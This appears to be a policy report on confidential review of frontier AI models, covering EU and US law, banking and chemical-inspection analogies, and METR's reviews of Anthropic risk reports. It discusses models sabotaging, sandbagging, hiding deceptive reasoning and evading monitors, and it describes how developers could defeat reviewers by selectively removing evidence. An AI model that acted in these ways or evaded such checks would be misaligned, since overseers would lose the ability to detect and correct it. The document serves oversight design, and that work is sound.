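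Free speech rights may limit laws that compel publication more than property rights do. On November 9 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, though it let the state require figures for their direct emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the judges saw the risk reports as predictive, subjective and potentially ideological. A developer could make the same objection to an order to publish its own estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. A regulator would face less legal risk if it asked for test results in confidence and published its own assessment.

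Even if xAI wins, the decision would have little bearing on confidential review, because the company objects to public disclosure. Review would still have to be confidential in practice, since developers could make much the same argument as the tobacco companies if a regulator had broad power to publish what reviewers find.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other existing law to binding review of frontier models. It gives the European Commission several powers over developers whose general-purpose models are on the EU market.

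Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

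The Act's "requests" are compulsory, and a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

A developer cannot refuse a request merely because the material is a trade secret. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, including outside experts, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Article 92 does not mention weights, and its reference to interfaces and other technical means fits inspection on the developer's servers at least as well as handing over a copy of the weights.

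Article 78 sets no penalty for an expert who leaks, so punishment depends on contracts, staff rules and national law. A developer could contest each request as not "strictly necessary" while its model stays on sale. The duty to delete data may also conflict with keeping a record for an appeal, unless the Commission treats a possible appeal as a reason the data is still needed.

The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2, 2026, and there is no well-known case of it forcing a developer to open a model to evaluators or taking a model off the market. It may have acted privately, since it can begin with a private discussion or a confidential request for documents. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have had no power to demand access to a purely internal prototype like the one in the Hugging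 Face attack.

### American statutes and public-records laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require outside review of frontier models, and no official or reviewer automatically sees the unredacted framework.

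The state's Office of Emergency Services does receive two kinds of confidential material: summaries of the catastrophic risks that developers find in their internal use of models, and reports of "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face attack did not trigger a mandatory report, because the law's narrow definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. State officials may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

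Illinois' SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028, an outside check that California's law lacks. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would also rely on an independent organisation, but its emergency restrictions would also involve officials and judges. Who holds the evidence affects whether journalists and rivals can request it, because public-records laws apply mainly to government bodies.

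| Who holds the evidence | Public-records law | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | California Public Records Act | SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
| An Illinois state agency | Illinois Freedom of Information Act | A general exemption for trade secrets that a company supplies as confidential, if disclosure would cause competitive harm |
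| A US federal agency | Freedom of Information Act | An exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| The European Commission | Regulation 1049/2001 | Exceptions for commercial interests and inspections, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure |
| A private auditor working for the developer | Usually none | The auditor's contract and trade-secret law |

California's exemption is the easiest to apply because it covers whole categories of reports. Under a general trade secret exemption, an official may have to review a file line by line to decide which passages qualify. That official may know little about AI, and a rival can file a request just to see what the official releases.

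Leaving the evidence with a private auditor avoids most of these requests but may weaken the penalties for a leak. The federal law that makes it a crime to disclose trade secrets applies to government employees and may not cover a private auditor hired by a developer. When Congress rewrote the pesticide law in 1978, it made wrongful disclosure a crime for the agency's contractors too. The FRONTIER Act or a later bill could do the same for reviewers.

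Any of these laws should distinguish between what a developer may keep from the public and what it may keep from the reviewer. SB 53's grounds for redaction are reasonable for a public document but too broad for withholding information from an auditor.

A court challenge can also make material public. American judges can seal documents, but they presume that court records are open. A law with limited court review, like the FRONTIER Act's emergency provisions, should let the developer file its trade secrets under seal from the start and give the opposing side's experts access on the same terms as the reviewers.

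### Bank examination

Banks have been subject to compulsory inspection for much longer than AI developers. The NTIA reported that ARC, METR's forerunner, suggested AI auditing could follow the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embedded a team in every major bank in the city.

Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round. A bank cannot withhold a loan file on the grounds that a rival would like to see it. If the examiners find unsafe practices, the regulator can order the bank to change them, and the regulator normally has to publish its final orders.

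Most of the evidence behind those orders stays secret. The examiners' reports, ratings and correspondence are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator even when the bank has a copy. The bank may show it to its directors and staff, and in some circumstances to its lawyers and accountants, but needs permission to share it more widely. This stops a bank from advertising a good rating, or a rival from demanding to see one. The federal Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination records, so the regulator can withhold them without proving that each page contains a trade secret.

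Congress also removed one reason a bank might withhold documents from its regulator. A bank that gives the regulator legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice, keeps the privilege against everyone else. A similar rule for AI might let a company show a binding reviewer its lawyer's account of a serious incident without having to give that account to everyone who later sues.

The penalties were tested in the case of Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner who had joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In 2014 he obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed and used them in his new job. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor theft offence and received probation. Goldman, which dismissed Bansal, later paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

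The fines on the bank are the more useful example for AI, because a reviewer who takes a training method to a new employer could not pay for the damage, but the employer could. A rival that expects a large fine for using a leaked method has a reason not to ask new recruits for one, and to question them about what they bring with them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Its depositors and investors learned this only afterwards, when the Federal Reserve published a review. If they had known earlier, they might have pressed the bank to act, though they might also have started the run sooner. Publishing a safety warning about an AI model would not cause a bank run, so in AI there is less reason to keep reviewers' conclusions secret than to keep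 their evidence secret.

Confidentiality can also hide a timid regulator. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman, secretly recorded meetings there and said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank. The Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason. The public could judge for itself only because she gave the recordings to journalists, which confidentiality rules are meant to prevent. An AI law could reduce the need for such leaks by giving an inspector general or a legislative committee the right to see the full file.

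Bank examiners are mostly public employees, whereas AI reviewers may come from a nonprofit with a few dozen staff and several clients. A bank's confidential rating also goes out of date much sooner than a training method or a set of weights. AI review could adopt the legal rules for bank examination fairly directly, but those rules would not protect weights as well as they protect loan files.

### Leaks that the law cannot repair

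A court can order someone who steals model weights to stop using them, and can fine or imprison that person, but it cannot recover every copy. Its orders work only against people whom the developer can identify and the court can compel.

Prosecutors usually cannot bring foreign intelligence officers to trial. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, partly to steal trade secrets, but none has stood trial. Longer prison sentences for leaking might deter a reviewer from accepting a spy's money, but they would not deter the spy, who could instead break into the reviewer's computers without the reviewer's knowledge.

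A developer may be unable to prove that anyone stole its training methods, because trade-secret law allows a company to use a method it discovers for itself. If a rival adopts a similar method six months after a review, its engineers may have learned it from the reviewer, worked it out from published research or had the same idea. The developer can make theft easier to prove by recording exactly what each reviewer saw and when.

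How much a developer can recover after a leak depends on who leaked and what they own. If a leak costs the developer $1 billion and the reviewer has $20 million in assets, the developer can recover at most 2 per cent of its loss from the reviewer. Unlimited liability would bankrupt a careless nonprofit without covering the developer's loss, and might leave nobody willing to review. A law could instead cap reviewers' liability for honest mistakes and require them to carry insurance, but keep full liability for deliberate leaks.

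When a regulator leaks a trade secret by accident, the developer may not have a takings claim, because the government did not authorise the disclosure. It might still be able to sue for negligence or misuse of the secret. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed a small drug company, Jerome Stevens, to pursue such a claim after the company accused the Food and Drug Administration of posting its manufacturing secrets on the agency's website, where they were available to competitors for months.

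## Reviewing summaries instead of raw material

A developer may prefer that a reviewer never learns its training methods, because no court can make the reviewer forget them. The developer can instead write out its case that a model is safe and have the reviewer judge that case, reading only some of the evidence behind it. Anthropic and METR have worked this way several times since 2025.

### How a review of a summary works

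The developer first writes a risk report. It states a conclusion, for example that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, then lists the ways the model might do so and gives evidence against each. The reviewer reads the full report, including passages withheld from the public, and usually some supporting documents. The reviewer sends questions, the developer answers them or revises the report, and the reviewer decides whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

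Some reviewers see only the developer's report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

METR's fuller reviews rate the main claims on up to three points: whether the reasoning supports the claim, whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly and completely, and whether METR agrees. A reviewer can therefore accept a claim but reject the argument for it. This matters in binding review if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, because a bad argument would not meet that requirement even if its conclusion were true.

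A careful reader can find many faults in a developer's report without seeing the raw material. The evidence may be too weak for the conclusion, the developer may have overlooked a threat, or a claim may be too vague for any test to refute. But the reader cannot tell from the report whether the developer made up its evidence or reported it selectively. If a company runs ten tests and describes only the eight reassuring ones, its report may still be logical, and the reader would not know about the other two.

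### METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports

Two of the reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. The third, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), asked whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

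| Review | What METR saw | What METR asked | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The full report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence on the model's autonomy | A checklist of assumptions to confirm, then details on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors | Sabotage risk is low, though parts of the argument may be overconfident |
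| March 2026 | The full report, with five passages that the public cannot read, and a draft internal review | More than two dozen questions about particular points | Risk is "very low but not negligible", but several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | A private supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey, plus material from the March review | METR sent a list of disagreements and discussed the survey and the model's mistakes with Anthropic | The report does not adequately support its conclusion, though METR accepts the conclusion on other evidence |

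The May review came closest to what would be a refusal under binding review. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it almost impossible.

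Even so, three of the 16 at first thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

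METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction might still speed up progress enormously.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original report's evidence alone. A summary can therefore be enough to reject a claim, and a regulator could have refused permission on these grounds without seeing any weights, code or training tasks. METR did need some private information from Anthropic, namely the wording of the survey and the missing answer, but neither would help a rival build a better model.

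Approving a model from a summary is harder. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. In March, METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. A binding reviewer who has to decide before release would have no such record. METR says that without outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

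A developer may also satisfy a reviewer by rewriting the report without learning anything new about the model. In May, METR dropped one objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey count, and another because it expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Both corrections were proper, but neither made the model safer. METR (2026) also published its review of the original report and recommends that readers use that review. A binding reviewer could also record whether the developer answered each objection with new evidence or only with new wording.

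METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deeper access may be most useful when the judgment is this close.

### Yes-or-no answers to agreed questions

A reviewer can sometimes learn a fact without seeing the document that proves it. In the October 2025 review, METR listed assumptions that its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. They included the following:

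- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its raw reasoning.
- No checkpoint had deliberately done badly on a test, as far as Anthropic had observed.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

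The question about raw reasoning matters because a model that loses reward for writing about deception may stop writing about it and go on deceiving. Anthropic at first indicated that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. One of METR's remaining objections, which cited this pressure, was that Opus 4 might be able to hide bad motives without putting them into words.

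By asking a follow-up question, METR found what appears to have been an honest mistake. It might have found the mistake sooner with a better first question, since "negligible" is a matter of opinion. "Did any reward in any training run depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning?" has a factual answer, and the reviewer can then ask how many runs it affected.

METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It had also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to employees, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. Employees who read the answers can no longer be interviewed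 as people who haven't seen them, so a reviewer using both checks would need to hold the interviews first.

None of this would reliably expose a company that lied. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer model. A binding arrangement could require a named executive to sign each answer and could cancel an approval that relied on a false one. That would give the company a strong reason to check its answers, but someone would still have to discover that an answer was false.

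Yes-or-no answers can also leak secrets if the reviewer may ask enough questions. Twenty answers can distinguish between about a million (2²⁰) possibilities, so a reviewer who can choose any questions could work out a model's exact size or the settings of a training run. The two sides should agree on the questions in advance, and the reviewer should explain how each follow-up bears on the decision.

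### Judging redactions and using a second reader

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its October 2025 report. METR used four criteria, and used them again in March:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the developer gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the removal struck a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
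- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In October, the redactions covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how model generations differed, and how its internal research was going. METR found them reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The published report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods, but it left out the figure.

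The March report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but METR could make them only because it had read the redacted text.

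METR was in effect acting as a second reader for the public. A binding review could also use a second reader when a developer does not want the review team to see a particular file. The regulator would choose someone independent, with a security clearance if the file required it, to read both the file and the developer's summary. That person would check the summary's figures and look for anything in the file that weakened its conclusion. They would also say whether reading the file might change a decision based on the summary alone. If so, the developer would have to improve the summary or show the reviewers the relevant passage.

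A second reader who does not know the rest of the case may not see why an odd result matters, so the reviewers should say in writing what to look for. An internal team is no substitute, because its members work for the company that wants the approval. This is true of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, even though it wrote its own reviews of the sabotage reports and Anthropic shared drafts of them with METR.

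METR's criteria also do not cover material that the developer never put in the report. A developer could leave an awkward result out of the first draft and still meet all four. The report METR reviewed in May had no redactions to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring results and the staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

### Random samples of raw records

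Reviewers can guard against selective evidence by choosing some of the raw records themselves. Suppose a developer has a million training transcripts and states in its summary that the model never tried to evade a monitor. If 1 per cent of the transcripts contain such an attempt, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The reviewer would see only 0.03 per cent of the archive, but the archive's size makes little difference. A sample of 300 records would work about as well for ten million transcripts. The sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction is roughly 3 divided by the rate of contradictions.

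This result assumes that the reviewer draws from the full set, that every record has the same chance of selection, and that the reader recognises a contradiction on seeing it. The table shows what happens to a sample of 300 when an assumption fails or when contradictions are rarer.

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one contradiction |
|---|---|
| 1% of records contradict the summary, and all the assumptions hold | 95% |
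| The reader recognises only half of the contradictions | 78% |
| The developer secretly removes nine in ten of the contradicting records first | 26% |
| The developer secretly removes all of them first | 0% |
| Only one record in 10,000 contradicts the summary | 3% |

The most important assumption is access to the full set of records, because a larger sample can make up for careless reading but not for missing records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out so much that no random sample of it could have given a complete picture.

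A developer could send an outside custodian a hash of each day's records as it creates them. If it later deleted or altered a transcript, the records would no longer match the hash. The custodian would not have to read the records. This does not help if the developer never recorded the event or removed the transcript before computing the hash, so the reviewer should also compare the number of records with the computing time used in training.

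Even if a sample contains no contradictions, the full archive may contain many. If all 300 sampled transcripts agree with the summary, the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the archive's transcripts contradict it. In an archive of a million transcripts, that still allows for thousands of attempts to evade the monitor.

Reviewers can find problems with fewer transcripts by drawing more heavily from records where trouble is likely. Suppose only 100 of the million transcripts contradict the summary, but 80 of those are among the 20,000 that set off an alert. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction, a reviewer would need to draw about 30,000 transcripts from the whole archive, but only about 750 from those with alerts, where the rate is 0.4 per cent. The reviewer should still draw some from the rest, in case the alerts missed the worst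 behaviour.

During the March review, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training tasks had failed on 4 per cent of them. The scan checked whether tasks encouraged a model to seek power. Anthropic's staff did a basic check and found that the unscanned tasks did not seem more worrying than the others, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. METR could have tested that finding by reading a random sample of the unscanned tasks on Anthropic's machines.

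Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors. Raw records from a few randomly chosen experiments would give a reviewer some idea of how common such errors are.

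### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control has a procedure that combines most of these methods. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997, a member country that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. The host country has no right to refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through what the treaty calls "managed access".

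Suppose inspectors arrive at a pesticide factory that another country suspects of making nerve agent. The factory has a secret manufacturing process that its owner wants to protect. The inspection could then go as follows:

1. The inspectors and the host country negotiate how much access the inspectors will have to each part of the site. The host must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
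2. Staff remove sensitive papers from the offices, log off the computers and put covers over sensitive equipment, which the treaty calls shrouding.
3. If the host does not want inspectors in every building, it can ask them to pick a certain number or percentage. The inspectors choose which ones, and can choose rooms inside a sensitive building in the same way.
4. The host can limit the analysis of any chemical samples to whether they contain substances on the treaty's lists or the products those substances break down into. The inspectors get a yes or no without learning the recipe for the pesticide.
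5. In exceptional cases, only a single inspector enters a particular area.
6. Where the inspectors have not had full access, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what they could not see has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The host may not use these protections to hide a violation, and the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

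A review of a model's training could follow similar steps. The developer would mask the model's architecture and the settings that make training efficient, but leave the tasks, transcripts and rewards visible. The reviewer would choose which training runs to examine. A program could search the scoring code and report only whether any of it rewarded disabling a monitor, and a second reader could check the masked material. The last step is probably the most useful one to copy, because it would require a developer that withheld something to find another way to answer the reviewer's question.

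Random selection has the same weakness in a factory as in an archive. If one of 20 buildings contains the forbidden equipment and inspectors choose five at random, they have only a 25 per cent chance of entering the right one. They would do better to choose mainly buildings with suspicious features, such as unusual ventilation, and add a few at random so that the host cannot be sure any building will escape inspection.

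Chemical inspectors also have two advantages over AI reviewers. They can count the buildings on a site, whereas an AI reviewer cannot tell from outside how many training runs a developer has done. Chemical production can also leave traces in pipes and drains that are hard to remove in 108 hours, while a developer could delete a log in seconds. An order to preserve records should therefore come before any negotiation over access.

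Governments and the OPCW have rehearsed challenge inspections, but no country is publicly known to have requested one. Many governments have accepted the detailed rules for managed access, but no one has tested them in a real challenge inspection against a host determined to cheat.

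## Limiting what reviewers keep and publish

A review produces its own confidential material, including notes, transcripts, test scores and drafts, which someone could steal long after the review ends. Developers would like reviewers to delete this material quickly and publish as little of it as possible. Both are harder when the review is binding, because a developer that loses may appeal, and the public will want reasons for a decision that blocks or permits a release.

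### How long to keep each kind of material

The longer a reviewer keeps a file, the more chances thieves have to take it. In the earlier example, thieves had a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing from a reviewer with weak security. If that reviewer kept a set of transcripts for five years, the chance of theft would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Deleting the transcripts after three months would cut that chance to about 1.3 per cent.

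One deletion date for everything would be a poor rule, because some secrets go stale much faster than others. A binding review could use a schedule like this one:

| Material | When the reviewer deletes it | What stays available for an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Login details and keys | On the last day of access | A log of when each account was active |
| Working notes and drafts | When the reviewer signs the decision | The written reasons |
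| Interview notes | When the time for an appeal has passed | Statements that affected the decision, with codes in place of names |
| Ordinary transcripts and test results | At the end of the review | The developer's originals, which it must preserve |
| Dangerous answers about weapons | As soon as an expert has graded them | A sealed copy of the few that decided the outcome |

Interview notes need particular care because they can harm the people interviewed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If a reviewer works only on company hardware, the company could read the interview notes. It would be safer to keep the notes on the reviewer's own system, with technical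 details removed and the list of names stored separately.

METR's account of its confidentiality rules, published in February, gives no deletion dates. It concentrates on limiting who can open a file. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to closed even to most of its own staff, and puts the level at the start of document titles and Slack channel names. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, it also makes a private copy of its analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. These measures reduce the damage from a careless colleague or a stolen account, but they don't limit how long METR keeps a file.

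Deletion schedules cannot remove what reviewers remember. METR uses mock questioning to prepare new staff for a friend at another laboratory asking what they are working on. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. One of its rules covers remarks that seem harmless. Staff may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a certain component, but they should not say that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because listeners could guess that the speaker has seen unreleased models.

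If a developer forbade notes altogether, reviewers would have to decide from memory. They would make more mistakes and have nothing to show an appeal body.

### Proving that a copy is gone

Nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A reviewer can sign a certificate of deletion, and a false one may be grounds for a lawsuit, but an honest reviewer may also be wrong. METR did not know that the database it exposed in May contained output from sensitive models, so the week before, it could have told a developer in good faith that all such output was in protected systems.

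Even a good response to a break-in creates copies of files. After someone stole its key in March, METR saved a complete image of the affected cloud machine and another of the researcher's laptop, then wiped the laptop. Investigators need such images, but deleting only the original files will leave the images and any backups in place.

Encryption reduces the risk from forgotten copies. The reviewer encrypts everything from one review with a single key and works on machines that cannot save unencrypted files. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, but this does not help if somebody has photographed the screen or copied the key.

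To guard against someone copying the key, the two sides can split it so that nobody holds all of it outside a supervised session. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, the shares can come from the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, with 11 subtracted from any result above 10. The developer receives the value at *x* = 1 (10), the reviewer receives the value at *x* = 2 (2), and the appeal body receives the value at *x* = 3 (5). Any two of them can combine their values to work out the line and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. One value alone fits all eleven possible keys equally well, so its holder learns nothing about the key. Real keys are much longer numbers, but the method is the same.

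With this arrangement, a developer cannot get rid of unfavorable evidence by destroying its own share, because the reviewer and the appeal body can still open the file together. Once the review is over, the reviewer cannot open the file alone. When the retention period ends, any two of the three parties can make the file unreadable by destroying their shares, so a developer that wants deletion needs only one other party to cooperate. The rules would have to forbid anyone from destroying a share early, since a developer and a friendly reviewer could otherwise erase the record of a bad approval.

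### Keeping a record for an appeal

A binding reviewer has to keep enough material for someone else to judge whether the decision was right, while an advisory reviewer can delete nearly everything after publishing because nobody has a right to reopen the matter.

Reviewers need to keep records of approvals longer than records of refusals. A developer will contest a refusal within weeks, so the record only has to last until the appeals are over. But hardly anybody has a reason to contest an approval until something goes wrong, perhaps two years later, when victims and legislators will ask what the reviewer knew. A sensible rule might be to keep the record of an approval while the model is in use and for a few years afterwards.

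The record needs to contain only the question, the reasons for the decision, the evidence that decided it, any evidence against it, and a list of what the developer withheld. For every other document the reviewer opened, the record can hold a hash while the developer keeps the original. If the reviewer read a random sample of 300 transcripts, the record can hold the random seed, so that an appeal body could draw the same 300 from the developer's archive. The developer should also be able to add documents, because a reviewer who alone chooses the record could leave out whatever undermines the decision.

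This depends on the developer keeping its archive intact. An American federal court may presume that electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it, and a review law could apply the same presumption to developers. The law could also suspend an approval if the supporting records were lost by accident, which would give the developer a reason to protect them.

An appeal over a test result may require running the test again, so the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model, including the one with its safeguards off. The appeal body would also need a sealed copy of the few dangerous answers that mattered, because ordinary serving software does not always produce the same answer to the same prompt. Keeping only the prompts might be safer, but an appeal body that reran them could not be sure it was judging what the reviewer had judged.

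### Storage by the developer, the reviewer or a custodian

| Who stores the record | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Thieves get no new site to attack | The developer could alter or lose evidence against itself, or produce it slowly |
| The reviewer | The developer cannot interfere with it | The reviewer's security may be weaker, and one break-in could expose several rivals |
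| A neutral custodian | Neither side controls the evidence | It is another site to protect, and it would hold files on every developer |

The reviewer is probably the worst place to keep large amounts of raw material. When METR learned in May that hackers were targeting it, it shut down nearly all its public services. A few days later it restored one of them without noticing that it had a fault, which exposed METR's database. METR takes security seriously and still made this ordinary mistake, and a reviewer that stores transcripts for years will have more time to make a similar one.

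Dividing the material by size avoids most of these dangers. The archive, which may run to many terabytes, can stay with the developer while the custodian holds its hashes. The record of the decision is much smaller. At 3,000 characters a page, 500 pages take up about 1.5 megabytes, which the custodian can keep on a machine with no network connection. If the custodian holds no share of the key, a thief or dishonest employee who takes the file gets only encrypted text.

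Some software customers already use a similar arrangement, in which an escrow agent holds the source code of a program they depend on in case the supplier goes bankrupt. Frontier AI has no well-known equivalent. A custodian would need steady funding from a source other than a single developer. It would also need enough technical staff to confirm that each deposit is complete, because an appeal body might otherwise open an encrypted file and find it empty.

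### The October negotiations over publication

What reviewers publish causes more open conflict than what they keep. In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' open letter, which set out minimum conditions on editorial control, access and protection from retaliation.

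A developer can influence a report without editing it, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report may write a milder one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A law could remove much of this pressure by giving evaluators a right to return.

In private, the companies asked for more than their public statements had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

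Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

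A right to redact can be nearly as strong as a right to approve, depending on what counts as confidential. If "confidential" covers everything the public does not already know, the company can remove almost any evidence from a report and leave its conclusions unsupported. OpenAI had that power over the Hugging Face report and redacted some parts lightly and others heavily.

In its October 14 proposal, METR also asked for timely publication, according to Reuters. Delay can be as effective as redaction at suppressing a warning, since one published three months after a launch cannot influence that launch. Some delay is reasonable while a developer repairs a flaw. METR and Redwood finished attacking OpenAI's monitoring system on August 11, and METR published the findings 72 days later, on October 22. A binding reviewer could announce its decision at once and withhold, until a fixed date, only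 the details that would help an attacker.

### The terms the companies agreed

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined" categories, according to the company's post as translated in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

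Fixing the categories of confidential information in advance prevents the company from adding a new one after reading a draft it dislikes. But even a narrow category can contain the most important evidence. Anthropic names computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a finding about how training changed a model may depend almost entirely on such information.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, set looser limits on what the company may remove and more detailed rules on what the reviewer may say. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on testing,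 internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion.

Apollo also needs the company's confirmation, or independent evidence, before it publishes what staff say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training task rewarded models for disabling a monitor. Apollo can look for the task in the training records and publish what it finds. If it cannot find the task, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

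The right to report a refusal is valuable, but readers will struggle to tell whether OpenAI declined because the engineer was mistaken, because the answer would reveal a secret or because the answer is embarrassing. Publishing the total numbers of requests and refusals would help. If a company declined only two requests out of 40, those two would draw attention, while 30 refusals would show that it was using the rule to stop staff accounts from being published. Apollo would also have to describe a refusal carefully, because if only three people worked on the task, even naming the subject could identify the engineer.

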